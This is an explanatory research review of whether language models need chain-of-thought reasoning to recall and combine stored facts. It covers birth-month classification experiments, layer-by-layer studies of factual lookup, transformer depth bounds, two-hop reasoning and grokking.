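Answering a question about a birth year requires no manipulation of knowledge, though Allen-Zhu and Li treat their retrieval results as early evidence that models need a chain of thought for manipulation. The model has the year stored in its weights but has trouble recalling it, and writing the month and day first lets it do so. On the even-month question, the model can already recall the month easily. After practice on 50,000 people, it could give the month as a number in a direct answer 99.4% of the time, and it wrote the month correctly as a hint on the even-month question 99.2% of the time. The hint therefore helped by giving the model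 a written month to classify, rather than by making the month easier to recall.

A hint's benefit does not seem to come from the extra positions it provides, since padding direct answers with four "dots" made no noticeable difference. Allen-Zhu and Li report this result in a footnote without scores, and four words are not much padding. But a hint for two majors can be about as short, and it makes a very large difference.

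### Reasoning about questions that need none

Recall of the invented people's months and majors was close to perfect, so hints had little room to improve it. Recall of real facts has much more room to improve. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps with questions that have no intermediate step to write down, such as who wrote a given book. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B because users can switch reasoning on or off in these models, which kept the weights the same in both conditions. The questions came from two sets of 1,000, the deliberately difficult SimpleQA-Verified and the template-based EntityQuestions.

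Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, including at *k* = 100, which means it produced correct answers that 100 direct attempts had missed. The advantage often grew with *k*, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score.

Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more with complex SimpleQA-Verified questions than with simple ones. If reasoning worked by breaking questions into steps, it should help most with questions that have several. The comparison is weak because about 90% of the questions involve a single lookup, but it doesn't support the idea that steps explain the gain from reasoning.

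They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the improvement was not just due to switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with more repetition up to about 2,000 tokens, then began to fall.

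Real reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions (a few were missing from that analysis). On a single attempt, meaningless text accounts for most of the gain. Over many attempts it does worse, and it never matches real reasoning. The extra tokens allow more parallel computation but not a longer sequence of steps, because the experimenters fixed the text in advance and the model could not write intermediate results into it. Strictly speaking, the tokens therefore can't get around the depth limit of a single forward pass, although Gekhman and colleagues suggest they do.

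The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the pass@*k* gain and worked much better than filler of the same length. They call the effect factual priming.

In one example, the model got a question about the tenth king of Nepal wrong when it answered directly, but answered it correctly after seeing a list of the first nine. This looks a lot like reciting a paragraph to reach a later sentence. The filter allowed the answer to appear in facts that did not link it to the question. With every mention of the answer removed, the facts helped less, but still more than the filler did.

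When a model recalls a wrong fact in its reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was right, and 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers. The gap shrinks but remains when comparing attempts at the same question, though this is still only a correlation.

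Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded. In models trained to reason, it recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, far below the rate for encoded ones. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones.

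Other knowledge tests show much smaller benefits. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that chain-of-thought prompting often makes a negligible difference on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU. The question format may explain part of the disagreement, because MMLU is multiple-choice and a model that cannot recall the answer may still recognise it.

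### Training direct recall

If reasoning only brings out facts that a model already has, training might teach it to give those facts directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tried this with reinforcement learning on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). For each question, the model gave five short answers with no reasoning, and training made the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The researchers removed any test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, so the model could not learn the test answers during training.

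On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, direct accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo 2 7B, and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy also rose on two other question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. In all nine combinations of model and question set, the trained model's direct answers were more accurate than the original model's answers with chain-of-thought prompting.

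Most of the improvement seems to come from facts the models already had. One or two attempts after training were often as good as 16 or 32 before training, but with 256 attempts the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. Training fixed about half of the questions that a model had first got wrong but had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 samples. It fixed 6–13% of those where the right answer had never appeared in the samples. On SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4–5%, training made no real difference, presumably because they almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce.

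The measured gains may be somewhat too large. A language model graded the answers, and Yang and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. Humans accepted 56 answers from before training and 64 from after, a gain of eight points, while the model accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14. The model never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected more correct ones before training than after. The samples are small, but some of the measured improvement could come from answers becoming easier to grade correctly.

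Reinforcement learning can also improve recall through reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models recalled more when told to think step by step, but did no better at mathematics. They then rewarded models for correct answers after reasoning, which raised performance on TriviaQA by 9.9% and by less on other question sets.

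Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, separated recall from answering by using two models. One learned to write down facts missing from the prompt, and the other, whose weights never changed, used them to answer. With Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-hop questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on the answers, without the written facts, reached 28.0%. The written facts helped, but they could include the answer itself, so the gain may have come from the second model copying a better guess.

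### Reading a gain from chain of thought

When reasoning helps a model compare two real people's birth dates, the improvement could come entirely from better recall. Suppose the model can state 70% of birth dates directly and 90% after reasoning, and the chance level for comparisons is 50%. Its recall ceiling for comparisons then rises from 74.5% to 90.5%. If its scores rise by the same 16 points, it was already using the dates it could recall, and reasoning only helped it recall more of them. If its direct score is 55%, almost 20 points below its direct recall ceiling, poor recall alone can't explain the failure.

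An experimenter therefore has to compare each score with the ceiling for recall measured under the same conditions. Restricting what the model writes also helps, because a long chain of thought can include related facts, false starts and thousands of tokens of extra computation, any of which might improve recall. The hints in the biography experiment contain only the attribute, which the model begins writing immediately after the question, so they are a better test of whether the model needs the fact written out before it can use it.

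Training could also change how much chain of thought helps. If reinforcement learning lets a model recall more birth dates when answering directly, chain of thought will improve recall less, even if the model is no better at comparing dates. Yang and colleagues tested only recall, so it is unknown whether their training would also make a model better at classifying or comparing the facts it can now recall.

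## Why might one forward pass not be enough?

A 12-layer model can look up Anya's birth month, and it can classify a month it has already written. It has trouble only when it must do both before writing its first word. Following the question through the layers helps narrow down where the second step could fail.

### Anya's question, layer by layer

Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time and can act as a lookup table, adding stored information when a token's list of numbers matches a pattern. To answer "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" directly, a model needs roughly five steps:

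1. Assemble the name. The program that invented the people chose from 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, so about 250 people share the name Anya and about 100 share Forger. Attention has to bring the parts together at the last token of the name.
2. Look up the month. MLPs at that token add what the weights hold about Anya, including October.
3. Move the month. Attention copies October from the name to the end of the question, where the answer will appear.
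4. Classify it. A later MLP maps October to "even".
5. Output "Yes".

The steps must happen in this order because a layer can only use results from earlier layers. In principle, two layers are enough. The first layer's attention assembles the name, and its MLP finds the month. The second layer's attention moves the month to the end of the question, and its MLP classifies it. Trained models spread the lookup over many layers, so the month may not reach the end of the question until a late layer.

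The model may use most of one pass to produce the month. If it then writes "October", the word is available from the first layer of the next pass, so every layer can work on it.

### Where models look up facts

Steps 1 to 3 are the best documented. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last token's attention to the subject's name in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. The models therefore seem to send the last token information about the question before information about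 the subject.

Geva and colleagues also translated the numbers at the name's last token into words, using the conversion that the model applies after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off ten early MLPs in a row, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead. So the early MLPs seem to collect many facts about the subject before the model has selected any of them.

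Attention in the upper layers then picks out the right fact. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention part. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the list at the subject's name, so attention was selecting it and not just passing along the top-ranked word. Translating internal numbers into words is an approximation, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, and it works worst in early layers.

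The parts involved in recall differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found the same reliance on early MLPs in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more. Corrupting the early attention outputs in these models had little effect, which conflicts with that finding, but switching them off completely supported it. In both groups, early layers mattered most for recall.

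### What happens after the first lookup

Two-hop questions include something like step 4, because the model has to use the result of one lookup in another. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. To find out what a token represented at a given layer, they copied its numbers from that layer into a second prompt that led the model to describe what those numbers encoded.

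On questions that the 32-layer Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate answer (Lennon, in this example) first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5. On questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. Biran and colleagues conclude that failures tend to involve a late first lookup, but the averages for their six models only partly support this. The intermediate answer appeared later in failures for four models, by just 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier for Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

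They then tested whether a result computed in a late layer would be more useful in an earlier one. In a method they call back-patching, they ran a prompt, recorded the numbers representing a token at one layer, and ran the prompt again with those numbers inserted at an earlier layer. This let the model process the result with layers it had already passed. Depending on the model and the token, back-patching corrected 32–66% of the failures.

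In those figures, a success means that at least one combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations, and Biran and colleagues had no way to choose a good one in advance. The model's weights could often produce the right answer, but with so many attempts, some of the corrections may have little to do with timing.

Models that read both images and text offer another test, because they must recognise what a picture shows before they can recall facts about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared 14 of these models on questions that either pictured a thing or named it, counting only pictures the model identified correctly. Eleven models recalled fewer facts from pictures than from names. In three models from the LLaVA family, the thing's identity became readable only in the middle to late layers,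 after the early MLPs that the underlying text models use for recall.

When Venhoff and colleagues copied the outputs of the text model's early MLPs into these three models, they recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions. Back-patching with layers fixed in advance recovered only 13%, which suggests that much of its success in *Hopping Too Late* depended on choosing the layers afterwards.

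If late recognition is why models score lower from pictures than from names, writing the name first should close the gap. Chain of thought reduced the gap from 12 points to one in Pixtral Large, a model with 124 billion parameters, but in LLaVA-MORE the gap stayed at 18 points. Late recognition may therefore not be the only problem in the smaller models.

Researchers have also questioned whether models always take the steps in order. The models in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) handled earlier lookups in shallower layers and later ones in deeper layers, but they had been trained on multi-hop questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-J and Llama 3 8B without extra training. On four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first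 intermediate answer became readable at the subject's name, at layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models recall many related facts at once and then select among them, so a plausible answer can appear before the steps leading to it are complete. They did not find answers appearing early in two-hop questions, which are the closest match to Anya's. Loose associations are also unlikely to help with invented people, whose names have no connection to their birth months.

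### What the theorems rule out

Mathematical results about transformers are relevant to this question, though they may not settle it. They model a fixed stack of layers as a circuit, a network of simple gates through which signals travel in one direction. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. AC⁰ and TC⁰ are classes of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ circuits can also use gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1.

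Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one forward pass is in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that, for an input of *n* tokens, the precision of each internal number grows no faster than log *n*. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a single pass therefore cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, once the input is long enough.

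TC⁰ includes the best-known parity problem, which asks whether a long string of bits contains an even number of 1s, because majority gates can be used to count. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the precision is also fixed, a single pass stays within the smaller class AC⁰, which cannot compute the parity of long strings.

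Li and colleagues also proved that with *T* written steps of chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve, if the length of its lists of numbers grows in proportion to log *n*. The model can write down the output of one gate at a time and read it back, so writing more steps makes up for its fixed depth.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a problem that looks more like Anya's. The prompt lists two functions, for instance each person's mother and each person's employer, and the model has to apply one after the other. They proved that a single attention layer must sometimes fail if

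*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*

where *H* is the number of attention heads (units that read earlier tokens separately), *d* is the length of each list of numbers, *p* is the number of bits in each number, and *n* is the number of entries in each function. The left side measures how much information the layer can bring to the answer position. With 12 heads, lists of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, it comes to about 148,000 bits, so the bound takes effect at around 11,000 entries.

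These bounds don't rule out a direct answer about Anya. The bounds on circuits concern inputs that grow without limit, but there are only 12 months, so a table with 12 rows is enough to decide whether a month is even. The bound on function composition concerns a single layer and functions listed in the prompt, whereas the biography model has 12 layers and stores the birth months in its weights. In a large enough network, weights that give the right answer for all 100,000 people must exist, even if they only store an answer for each name. The difficulty is finding weights through training that use the month, so that they also work for people whose months the model was not trained to classify.

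The main model eventually learned such weights for even months. Any explanation must account for why it needed so much training and why it did so much worse on majors. Too few layers may remain after the lookup, or the table for the second step may be stored in earlier layers that have already run. Training only on answers may reward memorising names. Or the stored month may take a form that makes its class hard to read. These explanations could all be true, but they make different predictions.

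### Too few layers

If depth is the limit, deeper models should do better, and giving a model more layers should fix its failures. More training should help only until the model uses its layers as well as it can. Models that run the same layers several times offer the most direct test.

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so, as Ge and Liao (2026) point out in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, it applies as many to "what's 2+2" as to a 30-by-30 maze. Recall can use up many of these layers. In the 48-layer GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, most of the attention heads that held links between subjects and attributes were in layers 24 to 45. If a fact arrives at layer 45, very few layers are left for further steps.

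Classifying a month needs very little depth, though, and the main model learned to do it with the same 12 layers after more training. Limited depth also doesn't explain why the model learned to rename months much sooner than to classify them. Turning October into "10" requires the same lookup as turning it into "even", followed by a table of the same size.

Comparison doesn't fit this explanation well either. The two names occupy different tokens, so the model can look up both months in the same layers, and comparing them should add only a step or two. Those extra steps could explain a modest drop in accuracy, but not why the main model learned to subtract months and stayed near chance on majors. Both subtractions take the same number of steps but differ in the size of the table.

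### A table in the wrong layers

A model may have enough layers but store the facts it needs in the wrong ones. Suppose it learned from ordinary text that October is the tenth month and that ten is even. The word "October" appeared in that text and was available from the first layer, so the model may have stored these facts in early layers. If it has to recall October and does so only at layer 20, those layers have already run and it can no longer use the facts in them. This predicts that supplying the recalled item early will help, whether in the prompt or by inserting it into an early layer, and that adding layers will help only if they contain another copy of the stored facts.

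In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small 8-layer models from scratch on invented facts. The models saw every fact on its own, but only some facts as part of two-hop questions. After long training, they could answer a new two-hop question if its second fact had been the second step of another question, but they kept failing if that fact had only appeared on its own.

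When a model learned a fact in isolation, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only converted it into output. From layer 5 onward, a simple linear formula could predict almost exactly what the upper layers would do. The two-hop questions failed because they require the upper layers to look something up, which those layers had never been trained to do with that fact. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal representations instead of words as input and no two-hop questions. Accuracy on the questions that had failed rose substantially.

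Anya's question resembles the ones these models did learn to answer. Her birth month has never been part of a classification question, but the step from October to "even" has appeared in questions about thousands of other people. The biography model started with no table of even months in its early layers, because it learned the set only from the practice questions. When those questions had no hints, it had to learn the set for months it recalled internally. A misplaced table therefore can't explain the main result well.

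The order of the model's layers could explain why practice with hints did so little for direct answers about majors. The hints give the model a written major, so it can learn the luckiness scores in its early layers. When it has to recall the major itself, it does so later in the pass, after those layers have run, and can't use the scores stored there. The same problem may also explain failures in models like GPT-4, which learned about months and numbers mostly from written text.

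Researchers still disagree about how far a first lookup carries over. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports that a model could not use a fact learned in isolation as either step of a two-hop question unless the fact had appeared in that position during training. By that rule, the biography model should have failed on every held-out person, but it clearly didn't on questions about months. Training length may explain some of the disagreement, because the first step began to carry over only late in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

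*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested the effect of layer order directly. The experimenters trained only the layers up to layer 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first fact of each pair and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. Direct answers to new questions stayed close to chance. The paper also points out that if facts were scattered evenly across layers, half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be about 50% if order were the only problem, rather than the total failure observed.

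This is good evidence that the right order isn't sufficient. But layers 12 to 24 learned the second fact from questions that named its subject in words. If the model represents a person differently when it infers who they are than when it reads their name, those layers may not be able to use the result of the first lookup. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training the upper layers on internal representations.

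### A weak training signal

Fine-tuning on direct answers rewards the model for making the correct answer more likely and ignores how it arrived there. For one practice question, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log *p*(correct answer | question)

A model can bring this close to zero either by looking up October and classifying it or by memorising "Anya Briar Forger: Yes".

The model has ample capacity to memorise the answers. The answers to 50,000 yes-or-no questions contain at most 50,000 bits, while the small corrections that Allen-Zhu and Li trained contain about 590,000 adjustable numbers in the attention parts and another 6.5 million in the embedding layer. A lack of space would therefore never force the model to use the month, although memorising presumably takes longer as the number of people grows.

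If this is the main difficulty, adding people should help more than repeating the same ones. Using answers that carry more information should also help, as should rewarding the model for the intermediate step. The biography results match the first two predictions, although the extra information in the answers cannot fully explain the advantage of renaming majors over sorting them.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* trained Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions with a second loss that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate answer at layer 10 of 32. The model still failed to answer new questions without chain-of-thought.

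That result suggests the weak signal isn't the whole explanation, but the number of examples was small. Llama was trained on 450 chains of facts, each in 30 wordings. The biography model was trained on at least 2,500 people and still used the month for only about a fifth of the test group. Training that rewards the intermediate step also doesn't reward the model for using it, so Llama could have represented the right person at layer 10 and still memorised the final answers.

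### A class that is hard to read

A model might store the month in a form that makes it easy to output "October" but hard to output "even". The final step, which converts the model's numbers into words, is linear. It scores each possible word by multiplying those numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. For this step to correctly answer whether a month is even-numbered, the single set of weights for "Yes" has to produce a high score for six months and a low score for the other six.

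Such weights nearly always exist. With lists of 768 numbers, 12 months or 100 majors can all lie in independent directions, and a flat boundary can then separate any group of them from the rest. If the month is clear enough at the end of the network, classifying it doesn't need another layer. But the boundary may leave little room for error.

A simplified case shows how much. Suppose that each of *n* values has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and that every list has length 1. The widest possible gap between a class of *k* values and the remaining *n* − *k* is

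gap = √(1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*))

The gap is 1.04 for naming one month out of 12 and 0.58 for separating six months from the other six. The table compares these gaps with the main model's direct answers, corrected for guessing, after practice on 50,000 people.

| Question | Values in each class | Gap | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month as a number | 1 of 12 | 1.04 | 99.3% |
| Month mod 6 | 2 of 12 | 0.77 | 97.8% |
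| Even month | 6 of 12 | 0.58 | 90.6% |
| Luckiness score | 1 of 100 | 1.01 | 91.6% |
| Luckiness mod 20 | 5 of 100 | 0.46 | 29.9% |
| Luckiness mod 5 | 20 of 100 | 0.25 | 14.5% |

Within each attribute, the score falls as the gap narrows. Merging also lowers the score more for majors than for months, as expected from the formula, because the gap shrinks by a factor of four for majors and less than two for months. When the gap is narrow, small differences between people born in the same month, such as traces of their university or employer, can more easily push an answer onto the wrong side of the boundary, and the model needs more examples to place the boundary accurately.

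The calculation is only suggestive, because real models don't keep every value at right angles to every other. Larger classes also have less informative answers, so a weak training signal would produce much the same pattern as an encoding problem. Training a simple classifier to read "even" from the model's internal state could distinguish the two explanations. If it succeeded after only a few training examples, the encoding would not be the problem. In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers of this kind to read attributes, but not classes of attributes.

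The other test is to use classes whose members already have similar representations in the model. A model trained on ordinary text probably represents physics and chemistry similarly, so it should learn to classify whether someone studied a science more easily than whether their major has an arbitrary score. If a weak signal were the only problem, natural and arbitrary classes of the same size should take equally long to learn. The biography model can't be used for this test, because nothing in its training text made physics more similar to chemistry than to music.

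### The parity of a sum

GPT-4 can answer directly whether two numbers in the prompt have an even sum, which is a useful check on all four explanations. Allen-Zhu and Li report no score for this, so it is weaker evidence than their controlled results.

The question seems to need two steps, adding the numbers and then judging whether the sum is even. A model can also skip the addition, because the sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd. Either way, GPT-4 can judge parity and combine two pieces of information in one forward pass. So if it fails to say whether a politician was born in an even month, the reason can't be that it doesn't understand "even" or that one pass can never fit two short steps.

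A narrower version of the depth explanation remains possible. Numbers in the prompt are available from the first layer, but finding a birth month may use most of the network's layers, leaving too few to classify it. A misplaced table would also produce this difference between written numbers and recalled months, because written numbers can reach tables in any layer. So would a hard-to-read encoding, if GPT-4 represents a written 10 in a way that makes its parity obvious but represents a recalled October differently. A weak training signal could also explain the difference, since GPT-4 has presumably seen a great deal of arithmetic, with no names attached to the answers, and far fewer questions about whether people were born in even months.

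The example therefore rules out only the simplest version of the depth explanation. A more recent experiment shows that direct answers can be hard even when the facts are in the prompt. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li gave models the birth years of three people, followed by three statements that each said another person was born in the same year as one of them. They then asked for the birth year of one of these other people, so the model had to find the relevant statement and look up the year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and no model reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and training on a trillion tokens. Changing the wording, the answer format or the network's design did not make the models reliable.

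These models didn't need to recall anything about the people from their weights, so where facts are stored and how they are encoded can't explain the failure. A lack of depth is also an unlikely cause, since following a link and then reading a year should take only a few layers in theory. Most likely, their training hadn't taught them to combine the two steps. Claude Opus 4.5 evidently did learn to, since it chained lookups through tables in its prompt perfectly, though Greenblatt gave it the problem and the tables more than once.

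## Can longer training or different data teach direct answers?

Small transformers can learn to compare stored facts in a single forward pass, including facts that never appeared in a comparison during training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a model on facts and comparisons together, and kept training it long after it could answer all its practice questions. The biography models ranked months fairly well after enough practice, but the main model stayed near chance on majors.

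Wang and colleagues attribute their result to grokking, a delayed improvement that researchers first saw in small arithmetic tasks. At first, a model memorises its training questions and does badly on new ones. After much more training on the same data, it starts to answer new ones correctly.

### Comparison after long training

The model had 8 layers and was trained on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. Each fact gave an entity's value for one of 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute had 20 possible values. The model was also trained on about 130,000 comparisons with three possible answers (for age, "younger", "contemporary" or "older"), but these used only 90% of the facts. It learned to answer test questions comparing facts from the other 10%, though only long after it had fitted the training comparisons.

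Wang and colleagues held out facts rather than entities, so the model may have practised comparing an entity's height before being tested on its age. A later study, discussed below, held out whole entities and got similar results.

Wang and colleagues got a different result for two-hop questions, using 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The model passed 99% accuracy on practice questions after about 14,000 steps. By then, it had scored at most 9.2% on new questions that recombined facts from the practice questions. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of these new questions correctly. But when both facts in a question had only ever appeared on their own, accuracy stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

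Their explanation for the delay is that the network can memorise answers quickly, but doing so takes up more of its capacity. With *N* facts and *φ* practice questions per fact, memorising everything means storing (1 + *φ*)*N* items. Looking up one fact and then another requires storing at most 2*N*, even if the network needs a second copy of every fact. At *φ* = 7.2, the ratio in the main runs, memorising takes 8.2*N* items, compared with at most 2*N* for lookup. Training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours the solution that stores less.

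Several of their results support this account. The improvement came earlier with stronger weight decay and with more questions per fact. At *φ* = 18, the model reached 96.7% on new two-hop questions before its accuracy on practice questions had levelled off. With *φ* fixed, changing the number of entities did not change the delay relative to the time needed to fit the practice questions.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It found that, on questions built from practised facts, transformers that share weights between layers follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking. On this view, the path forms early, and the extra training connects more of the memorised facts to it.

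### One copy of a fact or two

To find out how the model reached its answers, Wang and colleagues replaced its internal state for one token at one layer with the state from a slightly different question, then checked whether the answer changed. They found that for comparisons, the model looks up both values in parallel. By layer 5 it holds each value at its entity's token, and layers 5 to 8 compare the two. Meanwhile, the attribute's token supplies the three possible answers.

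The model looks up both entities' values in the same layers, so it needs only one stored copy of each fact. An entity's age is stored in those layers whether the entity appeared in thousands of comparisons or none. The values became easier to read at the two entities' tokens as grokking progressed, which suggests that early in training the model answered practice questions largely without looking up the values.

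For two-hop questions, layers up to 5 find the intermediate answer, then layers 5 to 8 use it to find the final one. The misplaced-table problem recurs here because the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact, and they have one only if that fact was the second step of some practice question. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites work by Johnston and Belrose that reaches a similar conclusion by measuring capacity. They found that answering two-hop questions directly often requires a model to learn each fact twice, while chain of thought avoids the second copy.

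The comparison result weakens the claim that one forward pass allows too few steps for a direct answer. Eight layers were enough to find and compare two stored values, and the biography model had twelve.

In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues removed the held-out values from the training data and gave the model only comparisons between the entities with missing values and others. The model correctly answered 99.3% of questions comparing two entities whose values it had never seen, where guessing would score 33.3%. It had worked out most of the missing values from the comparisons, although training did not require this. A transformer can therefore learn its own score for an entity from comparisons alone, which was useful here but could have hurt the biography models.

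### Comparing, sorting and searching

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model for 200,000 steps on facts about 1,000 entities and practice questions about 900 of them. The test questions involved only the other 100. One copy of the model learned to answer directly, and another learned to write the relevant facts first. The table gives accuracy on these held-out entities with 12.6 practice questions per fact.

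| Task | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four | 4% | 83% |
| Two-hop question | 0% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |
| Find the entity that meets three conditions | 0% | 7% |

The 91% accuracy is the best evidence that a model can compare stored facts about entities it was not trained to compare. Random guessing among the three would score 33%. A model with two of the three values stored and a sensible estimate of the third would be right about 75% of the time, so this model must usually have had at least approximate values for all three. Chain of thought raised accuracy by only five points.

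The sorting scores are puzzling because a sorted list starts with the entity that has the lowest value. A model that could find the lowest of three entities and guessed the order of the other two would get the whole order right half the time. The model that sorted directly scored 18% with three entities and 4% with four, which is about what random orders would get (1 in 6 and 1 in 24). It therefore seems not to have found even the lowest value. A footnote in the paper says that sorting scores include partial credit, but random orders would then score 33% and 25%, so the table probably counts only complete orders.

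The wider range of values in the sorting task might explain this. Pengmei and colleagues used values from 0 to 100 for sorting, to avoid ties, but only 0 to 20 for comparison, so the sorting model had to learn the order of about five times as many values. They didn't test direct comparison with the wider range, so the failure could be due to the number of values, to sorting itself, or to both.

The two-hop results agree with those of Wang and colleagues. Direct answers failed completely for held-out entities, while the model that wrote the intermediate answer generalised within 3,000 steps.

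The last task asks for the one entity with particular values for two or three attributes, and writing out intermediate steps hardly helped. In one version, the model always correctly listed the entities that met each condition, but then named the one that appeared in every list only 1% of the time.

The architecture also mattered. Pengmei and colleagues repeated the comparison task with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. A Mamba model of matched size stayed near zero on held-out entities, with or without chain of thought.

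Pengmei and colleagues also found that a model can write the wrong steps and still give the right answer. They measured the gap between how often the answer was right and how often the answer and all the steps were right. In comparison and sorting, the gap was near zero at first, widened partway through training and then closed. It was larger when questions involved more entities. They think the model finds shortcuts to the answer before it learns to follow its own steps. Some of the gap may instead come from small errors that don't change the answer, since a model that writes 13 instead of 14 for one entity will usually still get the comparison right. But partway through training, a correct answer after a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model used what it wrote.

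### How many practice questions a model needs

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* measured how many practice questions a small GPT-2 model needs as the number of lookups grows. The data covered 500 entities and 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher". The test questions were new but concerned the same entities as the practice questions, so this test was easier than the biography experiment.

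| Practice questions | Two-hop | Three-hop | Four-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 million | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2 million | – | – | 100% |

The amount of training data needed rises about tenfold with each extra lookup, or hop. The number of possible questions rises by a factor of 20, so the successful models were trained on half of all two-hop questions but only an eighth of the four-hop ones.

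Models need more data for these questions mainly because there are many different combinations, not because of the extra lookups. When the first two relations were the same in every four-hop question, 20,000 questions were enough. That fits the biography results, where the main model learned to subtract months but not majors, which form far more pairs.

The jumps in the table also show that accuracy can stay nearly flat and then rise sharply with more training data. Going from 20,000 to 1 million four-hop questions raised accuracy by about four points, and doubling that to 2 million raised it to 100%. We therefore can't tell how close the largest biography model was to learning to subtract luckiness scores, even though its accuracy stayed near chance.

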